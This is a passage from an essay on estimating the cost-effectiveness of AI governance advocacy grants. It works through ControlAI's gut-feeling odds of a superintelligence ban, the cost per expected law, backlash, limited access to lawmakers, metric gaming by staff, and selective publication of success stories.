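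Published estimates for AI governance are much rarer. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains the reasons for five grants worth over $1 million but doesn't estimate their probability of success or cost-effectiveness. lgonza's case for funding ControlAI relies on how fast the group recruited politicians and doesn't estimate the chance of a law passing.

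In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They say in a footnote that they produced these figures "mostly by gut feeling". The post was first titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, but they changed the title after readers objected. One of them said in the discussion that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. This is weak confirmation because colleagues at the same organisation share most of their assumptions.

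The same author had started by estimating the chance of passing each obstacle, but abandoned the calculation because anyone can lower a probability by adding more obstacles. That is a real problem, but the campaign has to pass all six obstacles listed in the footnote. A 10% chance of success requires an average chance of about 68% at each one. An average of 50% would give an overall chance of 1.6%. One commenter sensibly suggested that ControlAI publish its past forecasts and their outcomes.

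Even if the guesses are right, the smaller budget is better value. It would cost $150 million over three years, or $1.5 billion per expected ban. The larger budget would cost another $1.35 billion and add 20 percentage points to the chance of a ban, or $6.75 billion per additional expected ban. Both figures also depend on the assumption that a ban would have no chance without ControlAI.

### The cost of an expected law

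The same calculation works for a smaller programme. Divide its cost by the amount it raises the chance of a law:

cost per expected law = cost / rise in probability

| Rise in the law's chance from a $500,000 programme | Cost per expected law |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $100 million |
| 1 point | $50 million |
| 2 points | $25 million |
| 5 points | $10 million |

An evaluator who thinks 0.5 and 5 points are equally likely should average the points before calculating the cost per law. The average is 2.75 points, which gives about $18 million per expected law. Averaging the two costs instead would give $55 million, about three times the correct figure.

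The rise in probability is the hardest number to estimate. The best trial found a 5-point effect on co-sponsorship, not on a bill's chance of becoming law. Suppose the programme wins one extra vote, and there is a 2% chance that the bill would otherwise have failed by exactly one vote. If the bill then has a 50% chance of getting through the second chamber and past the governor, the programme has raised the bill's chance of becoming law by 1 percentage point, at a cost of $50 million per expected law.

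The cost and the benefit have to cover the same work. If the $500,000 is one foundation's half of a $1 million programme, dividing it by the whole programme's effect would make the grant look twice as cost-effective as it is. A foundation can compare the full cost with the full effect, or its share of the cost with its share of the effect.

These estimates don't account for whether the law works. In the 2-point case, the cost is $25 million per expected law. If there is a 40% chance that regulators enforce the law and that it reduces harm, the cost rises to $62.5 million per expected working law. If a similar law would have passed five years later anyway, the money buys five years of protection, at $12.5 million a year. That would be excellent value if the law prevented $1 billion of damage a year, but poor value if it prevented $10 million.

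### Opponents, backlash and spent access

A programme's budget leaves out several of its downsides. One is the reaction of opponents, who may have far more access to policymakers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. If a briefing programme adds 2 percentage points to a bill's chance of passing and alarmed companies respond with lobbying that removes 1.5, the cost per expected law rises from $25 million to $100 million. Teles and Schmitt warn that small early wins can mobilise the opposition. Such wins can also let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

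A programme can also make things worse. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, estimated that activism could remove a ton of carbon dioxide for as little as $0.07, but also that it could add a ton for every $1.04 spent. It considered harm highly unlikely but included it in the range. An estimate for AI briefings should also include possible harm. Suppose a programme has a 70% chance of raising a bill's chance of passing by 3 percentage points, a 20% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of causing a backlash that lowers it by 5 points. The expected gain is 1.6 points. Leaving out the backlash would raise the expected gain to 2.1 points and lower the cost per expected law from about $31 million to $24 million.

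For AI, the backlash could be larger than one lost bill. A commenter on ControlAI's estimate argued that warnings about AI risk had led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might respond to the same warnings by racing to build the technology. A ControlAI author replied that founders and researchers had acted as they usually do, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Neither side offered much evidence about how governments react, so a funder should allow for both possibilities.

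Access is also limited, since an office might have time for only two meetings about AI in a session. If one group uses a meeting to collect a signature, another may be unable to explain a drafting error before the vote. An exaggerated claim can also make the office less willing to listen to anyone on the subject. Other groups bear most of these harms, so they do not appear in the first group's accounts.

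### Targets and selective reporting

Miotti and colleagues present ControlAI's numerical targets as a strength. They write that a new graduate can be given a measure such as the number of supportive lawmakers and told to "make it go up", with no danger of deceiving themselves about progress. The organisation also counts public statements by lawmakers it has briefed about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and had counted 21 in the UK. It doesn't count statements about other AI issues, so staff have no incentive to drift towards easier subjects.

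The targets keep staff honest about the count, but the count can rise without making a law more likely. If a group's pay or funding depends on signatures, its staff have reason to approach friendly backbenchers, ask for a vaguer commitment and give up on a minister who needs six meetings. If it depends on meetings, they can spend the week meeting junior aides. The count of public statements also includes those that lawmakers would have made anyway.

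Funders can reduce this distortion by not tying pay or renewals to a single count, and by asking a random sample of offices what the meetings covered. In the Firetail interview, Teles distinguished measuring to improve an organisation's work from measuring to satisfy an audit, and worried that the first becomes the second once donors start looking at the numbers.

Published success stories mislead even when they are all true. Suppose 40 organisations each brief legislators on five different bills, 200 in total, and the briefings have no effect, but 10% of the bills pass anyway. About 20 bills become law, and about 16 of the organisations can publish a case study of a bill they supported that passed. A funder who reads only the case studies would conclude that briefings work.

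Advance registration shows how many bills each organisation worked on, including the ones that failed. An independent evaluator can then choose which cases to examine, instead of relying on those the organisation selects. The funder should appoint the evaluator before anyone knows the results, and give them the full contact log and the right to publish whatever they find.

Failure reports also show other groups what to avoid. *This Moment in Climate Action* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three failures of the climate movement: investing too little outside progressive circles, taking the wrong side in crucial policy fights and overestimating support for climate policy. An AI group has little reason to publish a similar list if it expects to lose its grant for doing so. A funder could change that by promising in advance that an honest report of failure will not count against renewal,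 and by publishing the results of all its grants together.
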